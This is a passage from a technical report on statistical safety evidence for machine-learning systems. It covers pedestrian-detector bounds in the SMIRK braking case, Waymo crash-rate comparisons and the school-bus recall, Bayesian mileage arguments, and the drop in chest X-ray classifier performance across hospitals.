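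The sampling part of the procedure becomes practical with a less demanding limit. If the model may get at most 1% of disturbed images wrong, about 23,000 images would be enough at 99% confidence, provided no disturbance changed an answer. With that limit, the developer could also count failures directly, without assuming a normal distribution.

The first stage would be valuable even without these tools, because someone must set a limit before a held-out bound can show whether a system is good enough. The AI Act may not set that limit in every industry. Its requirements reach aviation through sector rules such as EASA's proposal. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the EU also removed machinery and its AI safety components from the part of the Act that applies directly. The European Commission has until August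 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the Machinery Regulation. That regulation would be the natural place to set a maximum failure rate for an AI emergency brake on a forklift truck.

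## A pedestrian detector's error rate in a braking system's safety case

An automatic emergency brake for pedestrians stops the car when it is about to hit someone. If the brake relies on a learned detector, its safety case needs evidence about the detector's errors. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned part of such a system, together with its code and data. SMIRK is a research demonstrator that runs in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real car. But few public documents show in such detail how a detector's test results support a claim about braking.

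### How SMIRK decides to brake

SMIRK has a radar and a camera. When the radar finds an object that the car would reach in less than four seconds, the system passes the latest camera image to a detector, a version of the YOLOv5 network with about 7.5 million parameters. If the detector finds a pedestrian, a second network checks whether the object resembles the pedestrians in the training data. This anomaly filter compresses and reconstructs the part of the image around the object, and rejects the object if the reconstruction is poor. If the object also passes a check against simple rules, such as that pedestrians must be on the ground, the car brakes at full power.

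The operational design domain is deliberately narrow. It covers single-lane country roads in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line.

The hazard analysis found two hazards, that the car may fail to brake for a pedestrian and that it may brake for something else, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking. Failing to brake for a pedestrian is more likely to be fatal, but the driver can still brake, whereas a driver can do almost nothing about ghost braking. The detector's requirements therefore limit both missed pedestrians and false detections.

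Borg and colleagues built the safety case with AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. The method has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements for the model, preparing the data, training, verifying the trained model on data that did not influence it, and deploying it in the full system. Each stage ends in an argument, and the stages together require 34 items of evidence.

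The data had to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For example, they had to include pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres, and every box marking a pedestrian had to contain the whole person. The simulator generated all the images. Eight human figures each went through 616 scripted scenarios, crossing the road or moving along it at different speeds, angles and distances. Simple shapes such as cones and pyramids served as objects that should not trigger the brake. The developers trained the detector on three figures and tested it internally on two. They reserved a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker for final verification, which engineers from another company carried out on 208,884 images.

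| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% in the requirements, 3% in the test | 0.13% | 2.3% |

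The percentages in the first two rows are shares of all images, including those without a pedestrian.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but it does not meet them as originally written, either with or without its filter. Without the filter, it makes too many false detections. With it, 97.7% of the five-image sequences contain at most one miss, below the 99% originally required. The filter reduced false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23 but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972.

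The team also tested the whole system with a moving car. The car began to brake at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second. A better detector would not have prevented either collision, so the collision rate would be above zero even if the detector made no errors.

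### Where a bound would fit

A generalisation bound would belong in the verification stage of AMLAS, under the claim that the test results show the model meets its safety requirements. Borg and colleagues compare the measured rates directly with the limits. A held-out bound would extend the claim from the tested images to future images from the same distribution. It would depend on two other claims in the same stage: that the verification data are sufficient, and that the test platform represents the operational platform. SMIRK is both tested and operated in the simulator, so the platform claim is easy to support. A car maker would need evidence that simulated images are close enough to real ones.

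A training-set bound would not work here, because the developers deliberately used different figures for training and verification. The two sets therefore do not come from the same distribution.

No bound can show that 7% is the right limit. SMIRK's limits come largely from earlier publications, and the 93% figure is from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Pai instead derived the aircraft sign detector's limit from a tolerable hazard rate.

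As with Pai's sign detector, we can learn little about SMIRK from a per-image limit alone. At 70 km/h, a car covers about 78 metres in four seconds, and it needs about 24 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s². At ten images per second, the camera takes about 27 images before the car has to start braking, and one accepted detection is enough to trigger the brakes. A detector that misses 7% of images would have about a 10⁻³¹ chance of missing all 27 if its misses were independent, but a 7% chance if it recognised each pedestrian in either every image or none.

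The anomaly filter brings the system closer to the second case. Once it rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it, a policy Borg and colleagues summarise as "once an anomaly, always an anomaly". If the filter wrongly rejects a pedestrian in the first image, the car will not brake automatically for that person, however many more images the camera takes. The safety case therefore needs a limit on failures per encounter, where an encounter is one approach to one pedestrian.

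### How many encounters a target requires

Measuring an error rate to within ε with confidence 1 − δ takes ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) independent cases, by the two-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality. A test with no errors needs only ln(1/δ) / ε cases to support an upper limit of ε on the error rate. With δ = 0.001, the two formulas give the following numbers.

| ε | Cases to measure the error to within ε | Error-free cases to support an error below ε |
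|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 38,000 | 690 |
| 0.001 | 3.8 million | 6,900 |
| 0.0001 | 380 million | 69,000 |

For a demanding target, only the right-hand column is practical, and it allows no errors. Allowing one error raises the last figure from 69,000 to about 92,000, by an exact binomial calculation. The team has to choose between these plans before the test, because extending the test only after seeing a failure gives it a second chance that the calculation does not include.

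Pai's sample could be as small as 26,393 images because the per-image target was loose, but a loose target helps only if the detector's failures on different images are independent. Suppose the braking system may miss at most one pedestrian in 10,000. The team then needs about 69,000 encounters without a miss. If each encounter lasts four seconds and yields 40 images, a team that counted images instead of encounters would stop after about 1,700 encounters, which would support a limit of only about one missed pedestrian in 250.

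### Misses that occur together

Misses cluster strongly in SMIRK's results. Without the filter, the detector missed about 0.14% of the pedestrian images within 80 metres. If these misses were independent, about 0.002% of five-image sequences would contain two or more misses. The measured share was 0.13%, about 70 times higher.

The engineer can still use Hoeffding's inequality by treating each encounter as one case and recording the fraction of its images that the detector missed. This fraction always lies between 0 and 1, so correlation within an encounter does not invalidate the bound. The requirement is at most 7% misses within 50 metres. If all 92,592 images counted as independent, the allowance at δ = 0.001 would be 0.6 percentage points, and adding it to the measured 3.2% would give an upper limit of 3.8%. But the verification images show only 1,848 pedestrian scenarios, which raises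 the allowance to 4.3 points and the upper limit to about 7.5%, above the 7% requirement. The correct allowance is larger still, because in many scenarios the pedestrian never comes within 50 metres.

Even the scenarios are not independent, because the same three figures appear in all of them. For a claim about detecting pedestrians with a new appearance, the sample size n is 3. If the detector had recognised all three figures without error, the data would rule out only a failure rate above 63% among new figures, at δ = 0.05.

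With the filter on, one of the three figures, the road worker, accounts for about 2,600 of the 2,972 misses. All three figures followed the same scripts, so each appears in about a third of the images. Within 50 metres, the system therefore missed the worker in about 9% of that figure's images, the child in 0.9% and the businesswoman in 0.3%. The average meets the 7% limit, but the worker's rate exceeds it. The training figures wore office or casual clothes, so the filter probably treated work clothes as an anomaly. Borg and colleagues checked the child separately because that figure had the most errors over all distances, and found that the results met the limits. They did not report the same check for the worker.

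The average also obscures poor performance on pedestrians entering or leaving the camera's view. The detector alone missed the pedestrian in 16% of these images, and the filter raised this to 22%. There were only 1,031 such images, so they barely affected the overall rate, but someone stepping out from the side is one of the main reasons to have an emergency brake.

Strictly speaking, none of these bounds is valid for SMIRK, because the scenarios form a regular grid rather than a random sample. The simulated car also stood still while the camera recorded the images, whereas in use the detector receives only images in which the radar has found something on a collision course with a moving car. The test distribution therefore differs from the distribution in use, even within the simulator.

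### Reusing the test set

If the developers responded to these results by adding a road worker to the training data, the verification set would no longer be held out. They would need a new pedestrian figure for the next test, because all eight existing ones are already used across the three datasets.

A team that wants to reuse a test set can restrict what it learns from each test. If the testers report only "pass" or "fail", there are at most 2ᵏ possible sequences of answers after k reports, and so at most 2ᵏ models that the team could have developed in response. The union bound over these models adds k ln 2 to ln(1/δ). After 20 reports, the number of error-free encounters needed for a limit of one in 10,000 rises from 69,000 to about 208,000. If the same 20 reports instead give an error rate rounded to one of 100 values, the number is about 990,000.

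This argument holds only if the testers reveal nothing else to the developers. Looking at the individual pedestrians that the model missed is the most useful way to improve it, but once developers do this, the number of models they might build has no manageable limit. The final test then needs a fresh sample, which SMIRK's separate verification data provided.

### Weighting errors by expected use

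SMIRK's average miss rate depends on how often each type of pedestrian appears. If 1% of pedestrians resembled the road worker, 19% the child and 80% the businesswoman, the miss rate within 50 metres would be about 0.5%. Near a construction site where half the pedestrians resembled the road worker and half the businesswoman, it would be about 4.7%.

The safety case has no estimate of the real mix of pedestrians a car meets. Borg and colleagues designed the full dataset to resemble pedestrian deaths in Sweden, then increased the share of women to reduce possible gender bias. But deaths depend on how people drive now and how badly pedestrians are hurt, so they are a poor guide to that mix.

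Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, build the expected mix into the error estimate. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells and estimate two quantities for each cell i. Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in the cell, according to the operational profile. λᵢ is the probability that the classifier gets a random input from the cell wrong. The overall probability of misclassification is then

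λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ.

The method has four steps:

1. Choose cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. The smallest distance between two known examples with different labels provides a guide.
2. Estimate the profile from a sample of inputs. Kernel density estimation places a small, smooth bump at each observed input and adds the bumps together, so regions with many observations get a high probability.
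3. Draw random inputs from each cell, run the classifier on them and count the errors.
4. Add the weighted error rates, combine the uncertainties of the separate estimates, and calculate an upper limit.

The method adds many slightly altered copies of each example to an ordinary test, so the result reflects robustness as well as generalisation. Zhao and colleagues applied it to three artificial datasets of points in a square and two standard image datasets.

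| Dataset | Test error | Estimated λ | Cells examined | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points, main example | 1.80% | 0.49% | 62,500 | 42 minutes |
| Points, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.83% | 62,500 | 31 minutes |
| Points, dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% | 250,000 | 2.8 hours |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 3.65% | 170,000 | 20 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.4% | 23,000 | 43 hours |

The times are the published seconds per cell multiplied by the number of cells.

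The results for the sparse data are worrying because the test error and λ differ by a factor of ten. The method assumes that the data follow the operational profile, and if the test points do too, both figures estimate the same quantity. Zhao and colleagues see low error rates within cells as a sign that the network is robust. Another likely cause is that most cells contain no labelled example. For an empty cell, the method treats the classifier's own most frequent answer as correct, so a classifier that is consistently wrong there appears to make no errors. The two figures agree better for the dense data, as one would expect if this explanation is right.

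The published upper limits may also be too low. For the main example, the estimate is 0.489% and the upper limit is 0.490%, with a stated variance of 0.000004. The method's formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, which gives an upper limit of 0.88% with that variance. The published limit is correct only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation rather than the variance.

For images, λ is higher than the test error because the networks often misclassify the altered copies. The estimate may be too pessimistic, since the method assumes that all small changes to an image within a cell are equally likely, whereas real changes in lighting or weather follow patterns. Zhao and colleagues omitted the variance for the image datasets, so these estimates have no upper limits and could not yet support a quantified claim in a safety case.

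### What the profile costs

Estimating a profile does not require labels. A car maker could use raw footage from cars already on the road, provided the new system will operate in similar places. The number of dimensions is the difficulty. For CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues first compressed each image to 16 numbers. Dividing the range of each number into just ten parts gives 10¹⁶ cells, and examining them all at 6.74 seconds each would take about two billion years.

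They therefore examined only the most probable cells, and suggest that an assessor could assume the classifier is always wrong in the rest. If the examined cells cover 99% of expected use, this assumption adds one percentage point to the upper limit on the error rate. That is 100 times the total error rate allowed for a brake that may miss one pedestrian in 10,000.

Dong and colleagues extended the method by examining a random sample of small regions around known examples, weighted by the estimated profile. Sampling keeps the work manageable, but the weighting can count the profile twice. If the examples already follow the profile, common inputs are already common in the sample, and weighting them by their probability gives them too much influence. Rare inputs then have too little, which is the wrong way for a safety case to err. Dong and colleagues tried their framework on simulated underwater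 vehicles and a physical ground vehicle.

For a pedestrian brake, a coarser profile may be more useful. Engineers could group encounters by age, clothing, light and position, bound the error rate for each group separately, and weight each bound by the group's expected share of encounters. With 100 groups and a total δ of 0.001, a limit of 1% for every group requires about 1,150 error-free encounters in each, or 115,000 altogether. If the share of road workers is uncertain, the engineers can use the plausible value that gives the highest overall bound. The separate limits would also reveal problems such as SMIRK's that an average could hide.

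### What the automotive standards require

The car safety standard ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software fault. A detector that misses a pedestrian because its training data were inadequate has not malfunctioned in this sense. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers such failures. Under this standard, developers verify that the system handles known hazardous scenarios, then search for unknown ones and estimate the remaining risk.

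In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) explains that ISO 21448 requires a quantitative acceptance criterion for each safety goal. Developers must also set validation targets, measurable results that together support the claim that the system meets the criterion. Burton defines the criterion as the minimum probability that the system behaves as guaranteed when its assumptions hold, with each input weighted by how often it occurs in the operational design domain.

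A held-out bound from a random sample of real encounters would fit this scheme well. It gives an upper limit on the total failure rate, including failures in scenarios nobody has thought of, whereas a scripted test such as SMIRK's covers only the scenarios in the script. However, Burton points out that nobody can fully know the distribution of inputs for a system as complex as a self-driving car, so any measured failure rate is an approximation. He concludes that this measurement will usually not be enough. Developers also need evidence about what causes the model's errors and how well other parts of the system catch them. Two of Burton's example requirements, a maximum number of successive errors and an equal spread of errors across classes, would address the two weaknesses in SMIRK's averages.

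ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies the approach of both standards to AI components. Developers have to derive safety requirements for the component, justify their datasets, verify and validate the model, monitor it in use, and combine the evidence in an assurance argument. The document does not set an acceptable error rate for a pedestrian detector.

The number therefore has to come from a general principle about risk, and Dong and colleagues list several. Under British law, a company must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. Dong and colleagues consider average human performance the most promising benchmark for many autonomous systems. A driver-assistance brake such as SMIRK instead needs a comparison between a driver with the brake and the same driver without it, with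 the harm from ghost braking counted against the benefit.

### Driving models without a separate detector

All these calculations assume that the car has a pedestrian detector whose output engineers can check. Some newer driving systems have no such detector. A vision-language-action model, for example, takes in camera images and written instructions, and produces driving actions along with explanations in ordinary language. A fault tree for such a car has no obvious place for a miss rate per image, because no component is dedicated to detecting pedestrians. Engineers could ask the model whether a pedestrian is present, but its answer would be separate from its steering and braking outputs, so a correct answer would not guarantee a correct action.

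Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, propose reusable arguments for cars driven by vision-language-action (VLA) models and apply them to SimLingo, a research model that drives in the CARLA simulator. They are mainly concerned that a passenger might tell the car to do something dangerous, such as reverse towards a pedestrian, a hazard that SMIRK does not have. One pattern is used to argue that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other that it accepts safe ones. Each divides the claim by driving situation, and the hazard analysis lists nine, including crossing an intersection, overtaking and reversing.

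The safety case still includes a goal that SimLingo processes camera information properly, but this is much less specific than SMIRK's limit on misses within 50 metres. The claims about instructions are easier to test, because a tester can see whether the car obeyed. To support a limit of 1% wrongly accepted instructions in each of the nine situations, with a total δ of 0.001, a team would need about 910 error-free trials per situation, or 8,200 in all. The trials would have to be a random sample of the dangerous instructions that passengers will give. Passengers can say anything, so this distribution is even harder to estimate than the mix of pedestrians on a road.

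A test can still bound the risk to pedestrians from such a car, but it has to cover the whole vehicle. Each trial would be a complete encounter with a pedestrian, and a failure would be a collision or a dangerously late reaction. The test would still need 69,000 encounters without a failure to support a limit of one in 10,000 at δ = 0.001. But every encounter involves driving, in a simulator or on a road, whereas a separate detector can be tested on recorded images. A new version of the model could also behave differently in any situation, so results from the old version would not count towards the new total.

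## Road mileage as evidence for driverless fleets

Driving a fleet of driverless cars on public roads tests the whole vehicle, with each mile as a trial and each crash as an error. The crash rate already reflects everything that happens between a detector's mistake and a collision, so the safety case does not need a fault tree to estimate crash rates from detector errors. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has driven enough miles for some of its crash rates to be statistically meaningful.

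### Kalra and Paddock's calculation

In 2016, when Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles, two researchers at the RAND Corporation worked out how many miles a fleet would need. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the formula for an error-free test to the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its own death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive this far without a death:

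n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years.

The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum, because it allows no deaths. A fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers has only about a 9% chance of driving that far without a death. Showing that it is safer requires a longer test that allows some deaths and can distinguish two similar death rates. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the safer fleet about 43, a difference only just larger than chance could produce. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a test of this length would detect the improvement half the time, and that detecting it 80% of the time would take 11 billion miles. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

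Larger improvements take far fewer miles to demonstrate. By an exact Poisson calculation, a fleet with an 80% lower death rate would need about 580 million miles for the same 80% chance of success, in a test that allows two deaths. Reductions in injuries also take fewer miles to demonstrate, because injuries are far more common than deaths. Kalra and Paddock put the distance needed to show a 20% reduction in reported injuries at 161 million miles.

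Waymo has passed that distance. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts Waymo's driverless total at 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, and Waymo reports 271.3 million by June 2026. But Kalra and Paddock asked whether developers could prove safety by driving before releasing the cars. Waymo drove nearly all of these miles while running a public taxi service, so other evidence had to justify putting the cars on the road.

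### The crash record so far

Waymo compares its crash count with the number of crashes that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison covers surface streets in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and counts every crash regardless of fault.

| Outcome, to June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
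|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Airbag deployed, head-on collision | 13 | 9 | Not significant |

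The counts in the first three rows are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The 95% Poisson interval for the count of three serious crashes is 0.6 to 8.8. If the expected number of 58 is right, this interval implies a reduction in serious crashes of between 85% and 99%, even with so few crashes.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, has independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the crash reports that operators must file with the government and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police. This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. They compared these with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. A rate ratio of 1 would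 mean that Waymo crashed as often as human drivers did.

| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Waymo car hits the vehicle in front | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Waymo car is hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Side impact or angled collision | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| Cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

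The sample shows a clear overall reduction, but it is not enough to establish the rates for pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo's larger sample shows significant reductions in injuries to both groups, though that comparison depends on a benchmark Waymo chose.

The estimated reduction in crashes depends heavily on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo corrects for unreported injuries and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, whereas Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area. Dense districts have more crashes, so some adjustment for location is justified. Comparing Waymo's own figure of 0.67 with the lower human rate, the least favourable combination, still gives a reduction of 47%.

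Empty cars also lower the injury figures. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the more severe driverless crashes, from all operators, with human ones. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the driverless figure rose to 44%, which removed about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag deployments fell by about as much as injuries. This is a good reason to think that empty cars explain only part of the reduction.

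Jang's study needs no mileage data because it compares only the mix of crash types. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human-driven ones. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. Jang was right to take that ratio from coded data fields rather than the operators' written accounts, because a language model given the accounts identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the fields showed the automated car as the striking vehicle.

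The evidence does not yet settle whether Waymo's fleet has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found none in 50 million miles, but at the human rate in their data, only about 1.1 would be expected over that distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of recording none. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too small for a significant result. At the rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo's total would have to be one or zero to be significantly lower at the 5% level.

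### Pooling releases, cities and seasons

All these rates combine many versions of the software. Each new release is a new model, which strictly speaking starts with no miles. Waymo defends pooling because smaller samples have less statistical power, and notes that researchers often pool data on emergency brakes from several manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the whole programme's effect on road safety, but a safety case has to support the release that the company is about to install. A bad release changes a pooled rate only slowly. If a new release doubled the injury rate for ten million miles, Waymo's overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles.

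The alternative is to count each release separately. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars covered about two million miles a week, so they would have driven 16 million miles on a release that stayed in use for eight weeks. At the average rates, Waymo's cars would have had about 11 injury crashes over that distance and human drivers about 60, so a serious deterioration in safety would be detectable. But 16 million miles without a death would support an upper limit no lower than about 19 deaths per 100 million miles, about 17 times Kalra and Paddock's rate for human drivers.

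The safety case can count miles driven by earlier releases only if it also claims that the update made nothing worse. Waymo evaluates every candidate release before deployment, and describes its crash statistics as a later check on that process, not as proof that the cars are safe enough. This approach fits the recommendation in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) that an assurance case cover both whether a system is trustworthy enough to deploy and whether it will remain so as conditions change.

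The operator also chooses which roads its cars drive on. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven few miles, and none of the five areas it covers gets much snow. The benchmark adjusts for location but not for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to Waymo's future locations or to other companies.

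When a driverless fleet enters a new city, there is almost no local evidence of its safety. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where it had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet that was no safer would have had a 15% chance of having no serious crashes.

Operators also change the conditions their cars drive in after failures. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) announced a recall in 2026 because Waymo's cars could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. Waymo tightened its limits on driving in bad weather until a permanent fix was ready. According to another NHTSA recall notice, Waymo restricted freeway driving because its cars could enter closed freeway construction zones at speed. These restrictions are sensible, but miles driven under them provide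 little evidence about the conditions they exclude, so Waymo will need new evidence if it lifts them.

The death rate for human drivers also changes over time, so a fleet that is safer than today's drivers may not be safer than drivers ten years from now. Kalra and Paddock point out that the US rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars became safer.

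### The school-bus recall

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights while children get on or off. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for such buses and then drove past them. Waymo explained the cause in a filing published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included a feature to keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting behind or opposite a school bus as obstructing the bus and make the car move off.

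Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known incident occurred on 22 September. Engineers identified the fault in October and installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 police citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

Since nobody was hit, the fault did not appear in the crash statistics. Even a much worse fault of this kind could go undetected in them for years. Suppose that a car meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, wrongly passes one bus in 20, and hits a child on one of every 10,000 such passes. The fleet would then hit a child about once every two billion miles. Waymo's serious-crash rate is about one per 90 million miles, so the fault would raise it by less than 5%, even though the cars would be breaking a basic safety rule at one in every 20 stopped school buses.

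A safety case therefore needs a separate claim about school buses, with encounters as the sample. To support a limit of one wrongful pass in 1,000 at δ = 0.05, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a failure. At one encounter per 10,000 miles, that would take 30 million miles, or about 15 weeks at the pace of autumn 2025. Road driving would have been too slow to supply this evidence, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about eight weeks. The evidence would have had to come from staged encounters or simulation, as with SMIRK's pedestrian scenarios.

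The incidents continued after the correction. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The software had detected that the car might need to wait, so a test of the software alone could have counted this encounter as a success, which is why the trial has to include the remote assistant.

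In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had been adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said it had updated every car. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026), Waymo answered that it had received no school-bus citations since March. That is encouraging but hard to quantify, because the period includes the summer holidays and citations depend on a camera or police officer recording the car. A count of encounters with stopped school buses would be more informative.

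### Combining mileage with other evidence

Developers usually have other reasons to believe that a system is safe, such as design reviews, simulation results and the record of earlier releases. Bayes' theorem can combine these with mileage, but it normally requires a prior, a complete probability distribution over possible death rates, which engineers can rarely justify in detail. Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues have applied conservative Bayesian inference to driverless cars. This method requires engineers to specify only part of the prior.

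The engineers state only that they are confident to a degree θ that the death rate is at most some low value ε. They also choose the limit p that they want to support. The method then considers every prior that agrees with their statement and reports the lowest resulting confidence that the true rate is at most p. After n miles without a death, the least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p, where a clean record is most likely for a fleet that fails the limit. The confidence is then at least

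θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)).

Unlike 1 − δ, this is the probability that the claim about this particular fleet is true, given the evidence and the engineers' initial belief.

If p is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε is a tenth of p, the formula gives the following results.

| Initial confidence θ | Death-free miles needed for 95% confidence | Confidence after 76 million death-free miles |
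|---|---|---|
| 90% | 76 million | 95% |
| 50% | 300 million | 68% |
| 10% | 524 million | 19% |
| 0% | No distance is enough | 0% |

With a well-supported initial confidence θ of 90%, the fleet needs little more than a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. The reduction comes entirely from θ. If a company asserts 90% but its evidence justifies only 50%, it will report 95% confidence when it should report 68%, and no one could detect the mistake from the mileage. The choice of ε matters little by comparison. Setting it at a hundredth of the human rate reduces the required mileage only from 76 million miles to 69 million.

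A single death reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, because the least favourable prior can place the safe fleets at a death rate of zero, which the death has ruled out. To avoid this, the engineers must also justify a minimum death rate. If they can argue that no real fleet would have fewer than one death per 10 billion miles, then with an initial confidence of 90% and one death, they need about 500 million miles instead of 76 million.

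The method can also make the assumption behind a software update explicit. Suppose engineers are 95% confident that the old release met the limit ε, and 90% confident that the update did not raise the death rate. By the union bound, they can be at least 85% confident that the new release meets the limit too. Raising that to 95% then takes about 123 million miles without a death. At its pace in the first half of 2026, Waymo would need more than seven months to drive that far on one release. The 90% has to come from tests of the update itself, and Waymo's August 2025 release showed that a change to one part of the software can activate a fault in another.

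## Medical image classifiers moved to another hospital

Moving a diagnostic model to another hospital raises much the same problem as moving a driverless fleet to a new city. The developer may have a tight held-out bound, but it applies only to patients like those at the hospitals that supplied the test data. The new hospital may have different scanners, patients and ways of recording diagnoses.

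### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, measured how well chest X-ray models perform after such a move. They collected 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. They trained a standard network on 70% of the patients from NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both, used 10% for tuning and tested it on the remaining 20%. They used the Indiana images only for external testing.

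Zech and colleagues mainly measured the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the network gives a random image with pneumonia a higher score than a random image without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. They also set a threshold on each test set so that the network detected about 95% of pneumonia cases (its sensitivity), then recorded the share of images without pneumonia that it correctly classified as negative (its specificity).

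| Training data | Test data | AUC | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | NIH | 0.750 | 24.7% |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 0.695 | 21.2% |
| NIH | Indiana | 0.725 | 18.2% |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 43.2% |
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 0.717 | 17.5% |
| Mount Sinai | Indiana | 0.756 | 9.0% |
| Both | Both | 0.931 | 70.6% |
| Both | Indiana | 0.815 | 23.0% |

The AUC was lower in all five external tests, and significantly so in three. The other two involved Indiana, where only 39 images showed pneumonia. The local network's specificity had a narrow 95% interval of 41.9–44.6% at Mount Sinai, which gave no indication that specificity would be 17.5% at NIH.

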